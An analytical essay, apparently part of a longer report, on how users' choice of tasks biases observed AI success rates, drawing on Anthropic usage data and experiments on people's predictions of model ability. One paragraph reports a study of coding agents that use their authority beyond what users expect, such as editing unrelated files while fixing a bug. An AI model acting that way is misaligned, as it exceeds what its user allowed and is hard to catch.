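Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) compares the work researchers bring to Claude with how they spend their time. It covers 207,049 research sessions on consumer plans between August 2 and September 30, 2026. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that 128,914 of these came from chat and Cowork, a Claude product for longer tasks, and 78,135 from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

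The table compares the share of sessions for four activities with Anthropic's estimates of how much time researchers spend on them. The writing figures come from *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The other figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

| Activity | Researchers' time | Chat and Cowork sessions | Claude Code sessions |
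|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16% | 32% | |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideation and hypothesis generation | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

EconoTimes attributes the time shares to Anthropic without giving a method, so they may be inaccurate. Only a very large error would account for the gap in data gathering, since researchers would have to spend about 12% of their time on it instead of 28.6%. Data analysis has a share of chat and Cowork use only six points above its time share, a difference that a modest error could remove.

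The mix of fields could account for part of the gap. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but produced 32.7% of the Claude Code research sessions, according to IT之家. They presumably gather less data by hand than biologists do. If the time shares describe researchers in general, sessions largely from computer scientists would contain little data gathering even if everyone used Claude Code for all their work.

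Session counts don't measure time, either. A scientist who brings everything to Claude might talk through a hypothesis in one long session and fix an analysis in nine short ones. Ideation would then be 10% of her sessions, even if it took up half her time.

Research on ChatGPT users gives more reason to doubt that people keep a task for themselves when it makes up a small share of their AI use. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Yet more than two-thirds of the scientists used ChatGPT to generate and refine ideas, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*, which draws on an account in *Nature*.

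Liao and colleagues also found that scientists split ideation with ChatGPT. They often asked it to propose research directions, but when developing a specific question, they typically supplied the question or idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. A single "ideation" category would count both as work brought to ChatGPT and would not show the part the scientists did themselves.

Some work missing from one product's logs may have gone to another AI system. Ideation made up 8% of sessions in a separate sample from Claude Science, a research product that Anthropic released in beta on June 30. That is nearly four times its share on Claude Code and slightly above its estimated share of researchers' time. Scientists also use AI models built for a single purpose, such as predicting protein structures. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists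 and found that they used specialized models about as much as coding assistants, often to generate or classify data. Data gathering may look rare in Claude's logs partly because scientists do some of it with these specialized models.

Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, mainly active AI users in the life and health sciences. The scientists ranked ideation as the most important task for research results, followed by data gathering. In the selection rule, importance should raise *B* and make people more likely to bring a task to AI, so if scientists keep these tasks for themselves, something else must outweigh importance. EconoTimes reports several explanations, which are Anthropic's suggestions and not reasons the scientists gave. Data gathering often involves physical work, and ideation may occur within sessions labeled as something else. Some scientists may prefer to develop ideas themselves.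 Others may think current AI is not good enough, which is the only one of these explanations that involves expected failure.

Anthropic found that use rises with rated AI capability. Tasks rated in the top fifth made up about twice as large a share of use on chat and Cowork as they did of researchers' time, and about four times as large a share on Claude Code. According to a summary on a Korean programming forum, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), the ratings came from language models' judgments of what AI could do in theory. Because they are not success rates, the pattern shows that people bring work that looks suitable for AI, but not how often that work succeeds. It therefore doesn't establish Business Science Daily's conclusion that scientists use Claude most where it already performs well.

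In the same summary, most physical tasks fall in the bottom fifth of the ratings, where people hardly used Claude. The absence of these tasks could by itself produce much of the twofold figure. Researchers in laboratory sciences spend about 40% of their time on physical work, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). If they brought none of that work to Claude and chose among their other tasks without regard to its capability, each remaining task's share of their Claude use would be 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times its share of their working time. The multiple would be smaller in fields with less physical work, and it is well below the fourfold figure on Claude Code.

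### Which reasons bias the success rate

Suppose users keep back a share *k* of their potential tasks and bring all the others. If *P* is the system's success rate across all potential tasks and *w* is the rate it would have had on the ones they keep, the covariance formula becomes

$$\text{observed success} - P = \frac{k}{1-k}\,(P - w).$$

The bias depends on how many tasks users keep and how well the system would have done on them. Users' reasons for keeping tasks affect the bias only through *w*. In each invented example below, *P* is 60% and users keep a fifth of their tasks for a single reason.

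| Reason for keeping tasks | Success rate on kept tasks | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | 0% | 75% |
| Expected failure | 20% | 70% |
| Hard to describe | 40% | 65% |
| Confidential | 60% | 60% |
| Enjoyable | 60% | 60% |
| Forbidden to delegate | 80% | 55% |

Expected failure produces a bias only if the expectation has some truth in it.

Whether leaving out physical work biases the success rate depends on which tasks the analyst wants to describe. If they include only work that someone could put into a prompt, there is no bias. If they include the whole job, the bias is large. For example, if a biologist spends 40% of her time at the bench and Claude succeeds on 60% of everything else, then 60% is the right figure for her desk work, but Claude can do only 36% of her job.

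When users keep hard-to-describe tasks for themselves, observed success is probably too high, because the system would have to attempt those tasks without information the user has. Its success rate on them would rise if users spent longer explaining, so an analyst has to decide how much explanation to assume. Missing documents have a similar effect. Jerome Lecoq, a researcher at the Allen Institute, told Mackenzie in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* that the system couldn't read paywalled papers when it compiled literature reviews.

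Confidentiality has less to do with difficulty. Claude should be as good at adding up a secret budget as a public one, so leaving out the secret one should have little effect on the success rate. The rate could still be biased if confidential work is concentrated in harder fields, such as medicine. People may also take confidential work to a system that their employer has approved. That work would be missing from a study of consumer plans like Anthropic's, but not from AI use as a whole.

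Keeping enjoyable work would raise the observed success rate if the tedious work people hand over is also more routine and easier for AI. Just over half of respondents to Anthropic's June survey hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs. It's less clear that AI is bad at coming up with scientific ideas, which people might prefer to do themselves. Stephen Francis, a neuroscientist with early access to Claude Science, told Mackenzie that its suggested next steps very often included the top three he was considering, plus a few he hadn't thought of. Lecoq, however, said that human reviewers are better at connecting distant concepts. Two people's impressions of one product are not enough evidence to give a value for *w*.

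Rules against using AI for some tasks can bias the observed success rate in either direction. A teacher may forbid students to use AI for an essay because AI would write it easily, and leaving out such essays makes the rate too low. A hospital may forbid staff to use AI for dosing decisions because an error could kill someone. If AI is also less reliable at those decisions, leaving them out makes the rate too high.

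People may also keep a task for themselves, even if AI would do it correctly, because they would have to check the result. In the survey that accompanied the ChatGPT study, about 45% of the scientists said they had to spend time checking or correcting answers, according to UA.News. Liao and colleagues found that scientists doing the same kind of task followed up more often when a request needed more expertise. If the effort of checking leads people to keep expert work for themselves, and that work is harder for AI, the observed success rate will be too high.

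Several of these reasons can apply to one task. A doctor might keep a difficult diagnosis because it is confidential, hard to explain and interesting, and would still keep it if any one of those reasons didn't apply. Researchers could ask people to list their tasks in advance and run the system on all of them, but people may leave tasks off the list, as METR found when software developers withheld tasks from an experiment.

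## Experiments on how well people predict what AI can do

Experiments can test whether people correctly predict which tasks AI will fail, because researchers can run the system on every task, including those people would not have given it. The main experiments tested models from 2023 or earlier, so their success rates are out of date, but their findings about people may be less dated.

People's expectations of AI affect what they bring to it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tested this with grammar tasks, travel tasks and questions about images. Participants let the AI decide more often when they were more confident in its accuracy. The link was weakest for image questions, probably because participants already delegated most of those.

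### How one answer changes expectations for the next

Users cannot try a system on every task, so they extrapolate from a few results. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule users follow the human generalization function. The function, written *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), is the probability a person assigns to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to question *x′*. For example, someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage elementary math, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

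To measure the function, the team recruited people on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. Each did this for 15 pairs of questions, without knowing which model had answered. The 16,347 questions covered 79 tasks from two benchmarks. MMLU tests academic and professional knowledge, and BIG-Bench Hard contains tasks meant to be difficult for language models. The final dataset has 18,972 examples.

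In a pilot, most randomly chosen pairs didn't change people's estimates. The team therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would, and favored those pairs in later rounds. On 492 test pairs, BERT ranked a pair that changed beliefs above one that didn't 81% of the time. A baseline using only whether the first answer was correct did so 60% of the time. People therefore generalize in fairly consistent ways, and BERT's predictions suggest that a wrong answer changes their beliefs more often than a right one.

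Consistent expectations can still be wrong. In one example, respondents who saw Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. In another, the model kept track of the players in a soccer puzzle, then failed a puzzle with almost the same wording. In a smaller test with chemistry and logic questions, people generalized better from a human's answers than from a language model's.

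### Why a better model can have a lower success rate

The following example is from Vafa and colleagues, with invented numbers added. A user has 100 math questions and can choose between two models. The stronger model solves everything the weaker one does, plus multivariable calculus, but neither can do single-variable calculus.

| Type of question | Questions | Weaker model solves | Stronger model solves |
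|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Single-variable calculus | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Multivariable calculus | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 70 |

A user tries two models on one multivariable question each. The weaker model fails, so the user gives it only arithmetic, and its observed success rate is 100%. The stronger model succeeds, so the user assumes it can do all the math and gives it all their math questions, and its observed success rate is 70%.

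Whether the user is worse off with the stronger model depends on how harmful errors are. If a correct answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts *c* points, the user scores 40 with the weaker model and 70 − 30*c* with the stronger one. The stronger model is therefore worse for this user whenever an error does more harm than a correct answer does good. If an error subtracts three points, the user ends up with −20 and would have done better without AI.

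Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models, from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca to GPT-4. They used BERT to estimate people's beliefs after seeing one answer, then compared those beliefs with the model's actual answers. For a single question, the score is

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b),$$

where *y* is 1 if the model is correct and 0 if it isn't, *b* is the person's belief that it will be correct, and α is the weight on errors. Someone for whom an error costs α times what a correct answer is worth should use the model only if *b* is at least α/(1+α). An α of 1 therefore corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and an α of 99 to a threshold of 99%. The team averaged the scores and divided by the highest average that each model could have received. The table shows four of the eight models.

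| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of all eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. The team concludes that when errors have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them. This is probably because a better model more often gets the first question right, which raises people's expectations even for questions it will get wrong.

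At the 99% threshold, the scores roughly measure the chance of failure that people assigned to the questions each model got wrong. Nearly all the weight is on those questions, and dividing by the highest possible score removes most of the credit for getting fewer wrong, so the scores don't establish that GPT-4 would fail more often on the tasks people brought. The figures imply that people would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca slightly more than a 60% chance of success on the questions each model got wrong, with GPT-4 only one or two percentage points higher.

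If GPT-4 failed on 20% of all questions and Alpaca on 60%, and people brought questions in proportion to their beliefs, they would still get only about a third as many wrong answers from GPT-4 as from Alpaca. The beliefs are also estimates from BERT, and the respondents never chose which tasks to bring. The experiment shows that people misjudge where strong models fail, but it remains unclear whether these misjudgments are enough to make a better model perform worse in practice.

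### Whether models fail where people expect

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether models fail more often on tasks that look hard to people. They used 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography and science questions, and reorganizing information. Each question had a difficulty score that estimated the percentage of average people who would fail it, calibrated in a study of people's expectations. Unscrambling a three-letter word scored about 18, and a 16-letter word about 97.

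Every model was noticeably less accurate on tasks that people expected to be harder, but no type of task was easy enough for the models to be completely reliable. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty level, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on medium and hard questions. The main exception was easy science questions, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. People could therefore usefully rank tasks by difficulty, but they would have been overconfident about the easy ones.

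The larger models with more training to follow instructions were also more likely to give a plausible wrong answer where early models had avoided the question. In a second study, people often overlooked errors on difficult questions. A user who misses an error will count the answer as a success when deciding which task to bring next. If a study of usage data relies on users' own judgments of success, the missed error also raises the observed success rate.

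Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar problems in models from 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These anecdotes show that the problems persisted, but not how common they were.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that how hard math problems were for adults was almost useless for predicting which ones ChatGPT would fail. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to adults and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The average adult answered 67% correctly and ChatGPT 82%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for adults.

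The researchers then paid people for accurate predictions. One group of 911 predicted ChatGPT's answers, while a separate group of 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. On average, the first group predicted that ChatGPT would answer 80% of problems correctly, close to the actual 82%, but their predictions fell from around 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest. They misjudged which problems ChatGPT would get wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, the assumption that what is difficult for humans is also difficult for AI.

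Projection also affects how people learn from a result. Success on a hard problem raised expectations of ChatGPT more than success on an easy one, with a gap of about 13 percentage points between the hardest and easiest problems in the experiment. Failure on an easy problem lowered them more than failure on a hard one. These inferences are sensible for a student but were misleading for ChatGPT.

If users acted on these beliefs and brought ChatGPT only the easy problems, its observed success rate would still be about 82%. That rate would have almost no bias because the users' choices, though far from random, would be unrelated to ChatGPT's competence.

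The two studies probably disagree because they cover different ranges of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues' addition problems ran up to 100 digits, so it is easier to guess which ones a model will fail than it is with ordinary school problems. The tasks people could bring to AI also vary widely, so people's expectations are probably more useful for those tasks than for the mathematics test. Newer models would presumably solve nearly all the school problems, leaving few failures to predict.

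Two studies give mixed evidence on how well human judgments of difficulty predict AI performance. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments. They were more accurate on questions that human experts considered less difficult and more feasible to predict, but the models' confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used models' internal activity before they answered to predict their success on math and coding problems. The difficulty measured this way was specific to each model and differed systematically from human judgments. Both findings can be true, since people may rank tasks well overall but miss particular weaknesses.

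In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose in decision problems. Their average predictions were substantially closer to other people's choices than to GPT-4o's. The study concerns preferences rather than competence, but it suggests that people use themselves as a model of AI for more than judging task difficulty.

### Using AI for the wrong tasks

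*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Someone who believes this may give AI all of their tasks or none, when it would be best to give it only some.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested how well people predict what AI can do, using two sets of math problems. Humans solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants assigned each of 60 practice problems to a human or the AI and saw whether the answer was correct. They then chose who would solve ten more problems from each set. Using humans for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones gives an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for AI alone and 10.1 for humans alone.

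Some participants saw the AI as a humanlike "Morgan", and others saw it as a "black box". Of those who saw Morgan, 34% gave the AI both sets and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% of those who saw the black box. These results come from only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, participants who saw the black box also gave it both sets less often, but they didn't make the best choice more often, perhaps because participants misjudged which set was harder for people.

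A usage log from this experiment would show a 66% success rate for the AI no matter which problems people gave it. That would match the AI's success rate across all the problems, but it wouldn't show that some participants should have given the easy ones to humans.

People can also stop using a system because they misjudge it. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real answers that were useless. One group saw understandable mistakes, such as advice on where to install a car seat in answer to a question about brands. The other saw answers that were just as useless but stranger by human standards. In the group that saw the stranger errors, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group, and 1.3% later used the chatbot, compared with 3.3%. The chatbot was usually accurate,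 so the stranger errors misled parents about its quality. When people leave for this reason, both their easy and their hard tasks are missing from the log, which makes it smaller but doesn't necessarily bias it.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first released in 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group that included a task AI handled badly. The consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. A summary of the study, *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), describes two sets of work, one of which contained 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, such as developing a new product and planning its launch. On these, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced results of about 40% higher quality.

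The other task was a business case that the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would fail at it. Solving it required combining figures from a spreadsheet with information from interviews. Consultants without AI reached the correct answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% for the two groups with AI, an average drop of 19 percentage points. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers found that the boundary of AI's abilities was not obvious.

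This is strong evidence that access to AI can make skilled people's work worse, but weaker evidence about task selection. The researchers assigned the business case, so the results don't show how many consultants would have chosen to use GPT-4 for it. The success rates also describe consultants working with GPT-4, not GPT-4 alone. In usage data, a consultant who accepts a wrong recommendation may look the same as one who accepts a right one.

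### Predictions about newer systems

In a more recent study, *Potential of large language models for rapid clinical information support*, people and language models took a 15-point test on acute kidney injury. The participants expected the models to average 13.4 points, and the models averaged 13.5, with individual scores from 11 to 15. As with ChatGPT's math score, an accurate prediction of the average doesn't show that people knew which questions the models would miss or which models would do best. Most of the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were much less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026.

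People can also judge correctly whether AI can do a task but misjudge how much it will help. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used 24 tasks in easy and difficult versions, such as naming one Olympic medalist or five, and found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. AI would almost certainly succeed at naming one medalist, but using it would save little or no time. In the selection rule, this overestimate is an error in *B* or *C* rather than *q*. If it leads people to use AI for more simple tasks, the observed success rate will rise even though their expectations of success are correct.

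A user could instead ask the system which tasks it can do. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested this with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. The model's estimate of how many it could resolve was much too high, but its output was useful for ranking the more promising ones. Mathematicians who gave it only the conjectures it ranked highest would therefore see a higher success rate than if they gave it the full list.

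With agents, users have expectations about conduct as well as success. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) examines cases in which an agent uses its authority differently than the user expected, often in ways that are hard to notice. For instance, a developer may correctly predict that an agent will fix a bug but not that it will also change unrelated files. The experiments that report figures for both predictions and performance mostly used single questions, so they are weak evidence on whether a developer can tell which six-hour coding jobs an agent will finish.

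### How expectations change the bias

Suppose a system would succeed on 60 of a person's 100 tasks and fail on the other 40. If the person chooses which tasks to bring based only on how well they expect the system to do them, the observed success rate might look like this.

| Expectations | Brought from the 60 successes | Brought from the 40 failures | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 54 | 4 | 93% |
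| Somewhat accurate | 42 | 20 | 68% |
| Random | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Systematically wrong | 18 | 28 | 39% |

The bias grows when users' expectations are accurate, disappears when they are random, and can reverse when they are systematically wrong. The covariance in the formula is positive, zero and negative in these three cases, respectively.

Projection could produce a reversal with the stronger math model from the earlier example. A user might assume that multivariable calculus is harder for the model than single-variable calculus, and so bring only the arithmetic and single-variable questions. The model would solve 40 of those 70 questions, or 57%, although it would have solved 70% of the full set.

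People's overall confidence in AI also determines how far down the ranking they go. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker using AI with a true success rate of 65%. A worker who believes the rate is 70% delegates more than one who believes the true rate, and a worker who believes it is 60% delegates less.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can change the success rate seen in usage data, even when users rank tasks correctly. The first section's example has 100 invented tasks: 40 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard, with success rates of 90%, 60% and 20%. Suppose a user brings every task they expect to have a success rate above 50%. If their beliefs are correct, they bring the easy and medium tasks and see 77% success. If every belief is 35 percentage points too high (up to a maximum of 100%), they bring everything and see the true average of 60%, which removes the bias. If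 every belief is 15 points too low, they bring only the easy tasks and see 90%, which makes the bias larger.

The bias therefore depends on how well people rank tasks as well as on whether their average prediction is accurate, as it was for ChatGPT's math score and the kidney test. The evidence on ranking suggests that the bias is upward or close to zero. People's expectations were informative in Zhou and colleagues' tests and nearly useless in Dreyfuss and Raux's. For projection to reverse the bias, a model would have to do better overall on the tasks people considered harder, and neither study found a model that did. If people learn through use which tasks succeed, the upward bias should grow.

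## Why experienced users succeed more often

People who have used an AI system for months have had time to learn what it does well, so they may choose tasks better and fail less often. They may also have learned to write better prompts, which would raise their success rate even on the same tasks as everyone else. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic tried to separate these effects using conversations from February 5 to 12, 2026, with Claude again judging its own success.

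In this analysis, high-tenure users had signed up at least six months earlier, and all other users were low-tenure. Both groups used Claude in the same week, so model improvements over time can't explain a difference between them.

Experienced users bring different tasks than newer users do. Their conversations are 7 percentage points more likely to be for work, and their prompts take more schooling to understand. Anthropic sorts similar requests into request clusters. The clusters whose users have the longest average tenure include AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for a startup. Those whose users have the shortest include writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting food for a party.

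### From five points to three, then four

Anthropic estimated the advantage of experienced users three times, holding more features of the conversation fixed each time.

| Held fixed | Advantage in success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 5 points |
| O*NET task and request cluster | About 3 points |
| Task, cluster, model, use case and country | About 4 points |

The second and third estimates use fixed effects, which give each category of conversation its own baseline success rate. With one set of categories, the regression is

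$$\text{success}_i = \alpha_{k(i)} + \beta \times \text{tenure}_i + \text{error}_i,$$

where α is the baseline for the category *k* that contains conversation *i*, and tenure is 1 for an experienced user and 0 for anyone else. The advantage, β, is a weighted average of the gaps between the two groups within each category. Large categories that both groups use heavily count most. A category that only experienced users bring has no effect on β, because it has no newer users to compare them with.

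The following invented numbers reproduce the fall from 5 points to 3.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Success on editing | 77% | 80% |
| Success on data analysis | 57% | 60% |
| Share of requests that are editing | 50% | 60% |
| Overall success | 67% | 72% |

Experienced users' overall success rate is 5 percentage points higher than that of less experienced users. They would still have a 3-point lead if both groups brought the same mix of tasks, because they succeed 3 points more often at each kind of task. The other 2 points come from their choice of tasks. Experienced users bring more editing and less data analysis, with a shift of 10 points in the share of tasks, and editing has a success rate 20 points higher than data analysis.

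By the same reasoning, the choice of category accounts for about 2 of the 5 points in Anthropic's data, or 40% of the raw gap. Before rounding, the raw gap could be anywhere from 4.5 to 5.5 points and the remainder anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5, so from rounding alone, the share could be anywhere from 22% to 55%.

Experienced users tend to bring tasks from categories in which Claude succeeds more often. This is a little surprising because their work looks more demanding. AI research, for example, sounds harder than writing a haiku.

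Anthropic's summary describes experienced users as having a 10% higher success rate that task selection doesn't explain. This overstates the result, because the fixed effects explain part of the raw gap. Also, a 5-point gap equals 10% only if newer users succeed about half the time, which would be well below the 67% average on Claude.ai in November.

Adding controls for the model, the use case (work, personal or coursework) and the country raises the estimate to about 4 points. This suggests that, within a category, experienced users more often have the kinds of conversations that tend to fail. For example, a spreadsheet for a client may have to meet more requirements than one for a family holiday, and experienced users bring more work requests. Task choice would then lower their success rate within each category, even though they choose categories with higher success rates. But Anthropic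 added the controls together, so it's unclear which one matters, and some of the rise could be due to rounding.

The best estimate depends on what counts as learning. Someone who stops asking Claude for things it does badly has learned something useful. The 5-point estimate includes that benefit, while the 3-point estimate leaves most of it out. If people also learn when to switch to a stronger model, holding the model fixed removes part of the benefit of that learning from the estimate.

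### Differences that remain within a category

Request clusters, like O*NET tasks, can mix easy and hard requests. A financial analysis cluster could include calculating a single ratio and building a full valuation. Suppose easy requests in a cluster succeed 90% of the time and hard ones 50%. If easy requests make up 50% of newer users' requests and 57.5% of experienced users' requests, the experienced users will succeed 3 percentage points more often without being any better at prompting.

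Task choice could also make experienced users' advantage look smaller than it is. If only 42.5% of their requests were simple, their choices would lower their success rate by 3 points, and an observed advantage of 3 points would mean a real one of 6. There is some evidence for this, since their prompts require about 6% more schooling to understand, or roughly 0.7 years. But the effect is probably small. The January report's four-point gap between the simplest and college-level prompts suggests that 0.7 years would change the success rate by less than a point.

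Experienced users are also more likely to iterate with Claude, and 8.7 percentage points less likely to hand over an instruction with little back-and-forth, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Extra rounds give Claude more chances to get the task right. Iterating may be a skill that people learn, but it may also reflect how much they need the result. Someone preparing a budget for work has more reason to correct a bad answer than someone who asked for a haiku out of curiosity.

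### Users who left and users who came early

The high-tenure group contains only people who were still using Claude in February. Anthropic acknowledges this survivorship bias, which could produce the whole advantage even if no one improved. Suppose half of the people who signed up last summer have work that Claude does well 75% of the time, and the other half have work it does well 59% of the time. Their average is 67%. If three-quarters of the first group stay but only a quarter of the second, the average among those who remain is 71%, or 4 points higher.

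This selection happens between people rather than between single tasks. Fixed effects for task category remove it only to the extent that the two halves of users bring different categories of work. If both halves ask for financial analysis, but one has tidy data and the other has scanned invoices, the estimate still includes the advantage of tidier data.

Enough users can leave an AI service to affect the success rate among those who stay. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers and other users access to hundreds of models. About 40% of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active in the fifth month, one of the highest retention rates in the study. The team believes that those who stay have found a model that fits their work particularly well.

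That explanation is a hypothesis, because the team could not see the text of the requests and did not measure success. Leaving a model on OpenRouter is also easier than leaving Claude.ai, since other models are available through the same account. The 40% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many Claude.ai users stay, but it makes the departures in the example above look realistic.

Early adopters may also have differed from later ones from the start. If they were more technical or more used to writing precise instructions, they would have succeeded more often even in their first week. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements brought in many first-time users around the sample week, which probably widened this difference. Anthropic says the results are similar however it defines high tenure, but moving the cutoff from six months to three, for example, would still leave the newest users in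 the low-tenure group.

The arrival of new users also affects the overall success rate. If experienced users had a success rate 5 percentage points higher than new users, and their share of conversations fell from 60% to 40%, the overall rate would fall by one point, even if neither Claude nor any of its users had changed.

### How much of the advantage is learning

Anthropic says its results are consistent with learning-by-doing, meaning that people get better at using Claude through practice. It also names early adoption and survivorship as alternative explanations, but argues that its regressions rule out simple versions of them, such as experienced users bringing different kinds of tasks. The regressions compare different people in one week and don't follow anyone over time, so they can't establish The Decoder's stronger conclusion that getting good results from AI is "a skill that improves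 with practice".

A study of another chatbot gives some reason to doubt that users keep learning for months. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analyzed 139,535 sessions from 7,955 users of a chatbot that offered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated what each opening prompt asked for from its wording, such as "please write me a". Users settled into habits of wording within a few sessions and reused phrases from their earliest sessions 5 to 50 times as often as would otherwise be expected.

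People who varied their wording more in their early sessions kept using the chatbot longer. This fits the survivorship explanation, since those who stayed already behaved differently near the start. However, Zhu and colleagues did not measure success, and a person can keep the same phrasing while getting better at choosing tasks or checking answers. Users began experimenting again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so a new model may restart learning that had stopped.

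Anthropic could test the explanations by taking everyone who signed up in one week last summer and comparing the first conversations of users who stayed with those of users who left. If the users who stayed were already 4 points more successful, survivorship would be enough to explain the advantage. If the two groups started with similar success rates and the users who stayed later succeeded more often than newcomers using the same models, learning would be the better explanation. For now, the evidence supports a modest advantage within categories but doesn't show how much of it comes from practice.

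### Choosing a model for the task

Users who have decided to bring a task often have to choose a model as well. Claude comes in three classes, of which Opus is the most capable and the most expensive. In the terms of the selection rule, a user should choose Opus over Sonnet, the default on Claude.ai, when

$$(q_{\text{Opus}} - q_{\text{Sonnet}}) \times B > C_{\text{Opus}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}.$$

Opus has a higher price on the API, and Claude.ai users who choose it reach their usage limits sooner. It is worth choosing for valuable tasks on which the user expects it to do noticeably better. There is little reason to choose it for a task that both models would do well or both would fail.

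Anthropic found that users' choices fit this rule. Paying Claude.ai users used Opus for 51% of all conversations, but for 55% of those on computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of those on educational tasks. Students may be more careful with their usage limits, or Sonnet may already be good enough for most of what they ask.

The share handled by Opus also rises with the hourly wage of the workers who usually do the task, by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points on the API for each extra $10 an hour. A task from an $80-an-hour job is therefore about 6 points more likely to go to Opus than one from a $40-an-hour job on Claude.ai, and about 11 points more likely on the API.

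The Claude.ai slope may partly reflect who pays for an account. Opus handles 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors' tasks on Claude.ai. Both shares are well below those for paying users, so this comparison probably includes free accounts. If people with programming tasks are more likely to pay, Opus would handle a larger share of programming tasks even if paying users never switched models to suit the task.

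### Why raw success rates can rank models wrongly

Suppose users have equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and that Sonnet succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, while Opus succeeds on 94% and 60%. The table shows the observed success rates for different ways of assigning tasks to Opus, with Sonnet handling the rest.

| Opus handles | Opus success | Sonnet success | Apparent advantage of Opus |
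|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of hard, 50% of easy | 77% | 70% | 7 points |
| 55% of hard, 45% of easy | 75% | 72% | 3 points |
| 70% of hard, 30% of easy | 70% | 78% | −8 points |

The middle row uses a division like the one between computer and educational tasks on Claude.ai, which is already enough to make Opus's advantage look about half its true size. When Opus handles roughly 60% of the hard tasks and 40% of the easy ones, the weaker model appears as good as Opus. The true division could be more uneven than the published shares suggest, because users may give Opus the hard programming tasks and Sonnet the easy ones.

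Comparing the models within O*NET tasks would help but would miss this choice. A provider could solve the problem by randomly assigning the model for a small share of requests.

The mix of products also differs between models. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that Opus handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork. Coding sessions would therefore count for far more in an overall success rate for Opus than in one for Sonnet. When the team compared how much autonomy users gave Claude in each product, it checked the result among conversations that used the same model. A comparison of models would similarly need to be checked within a single product.

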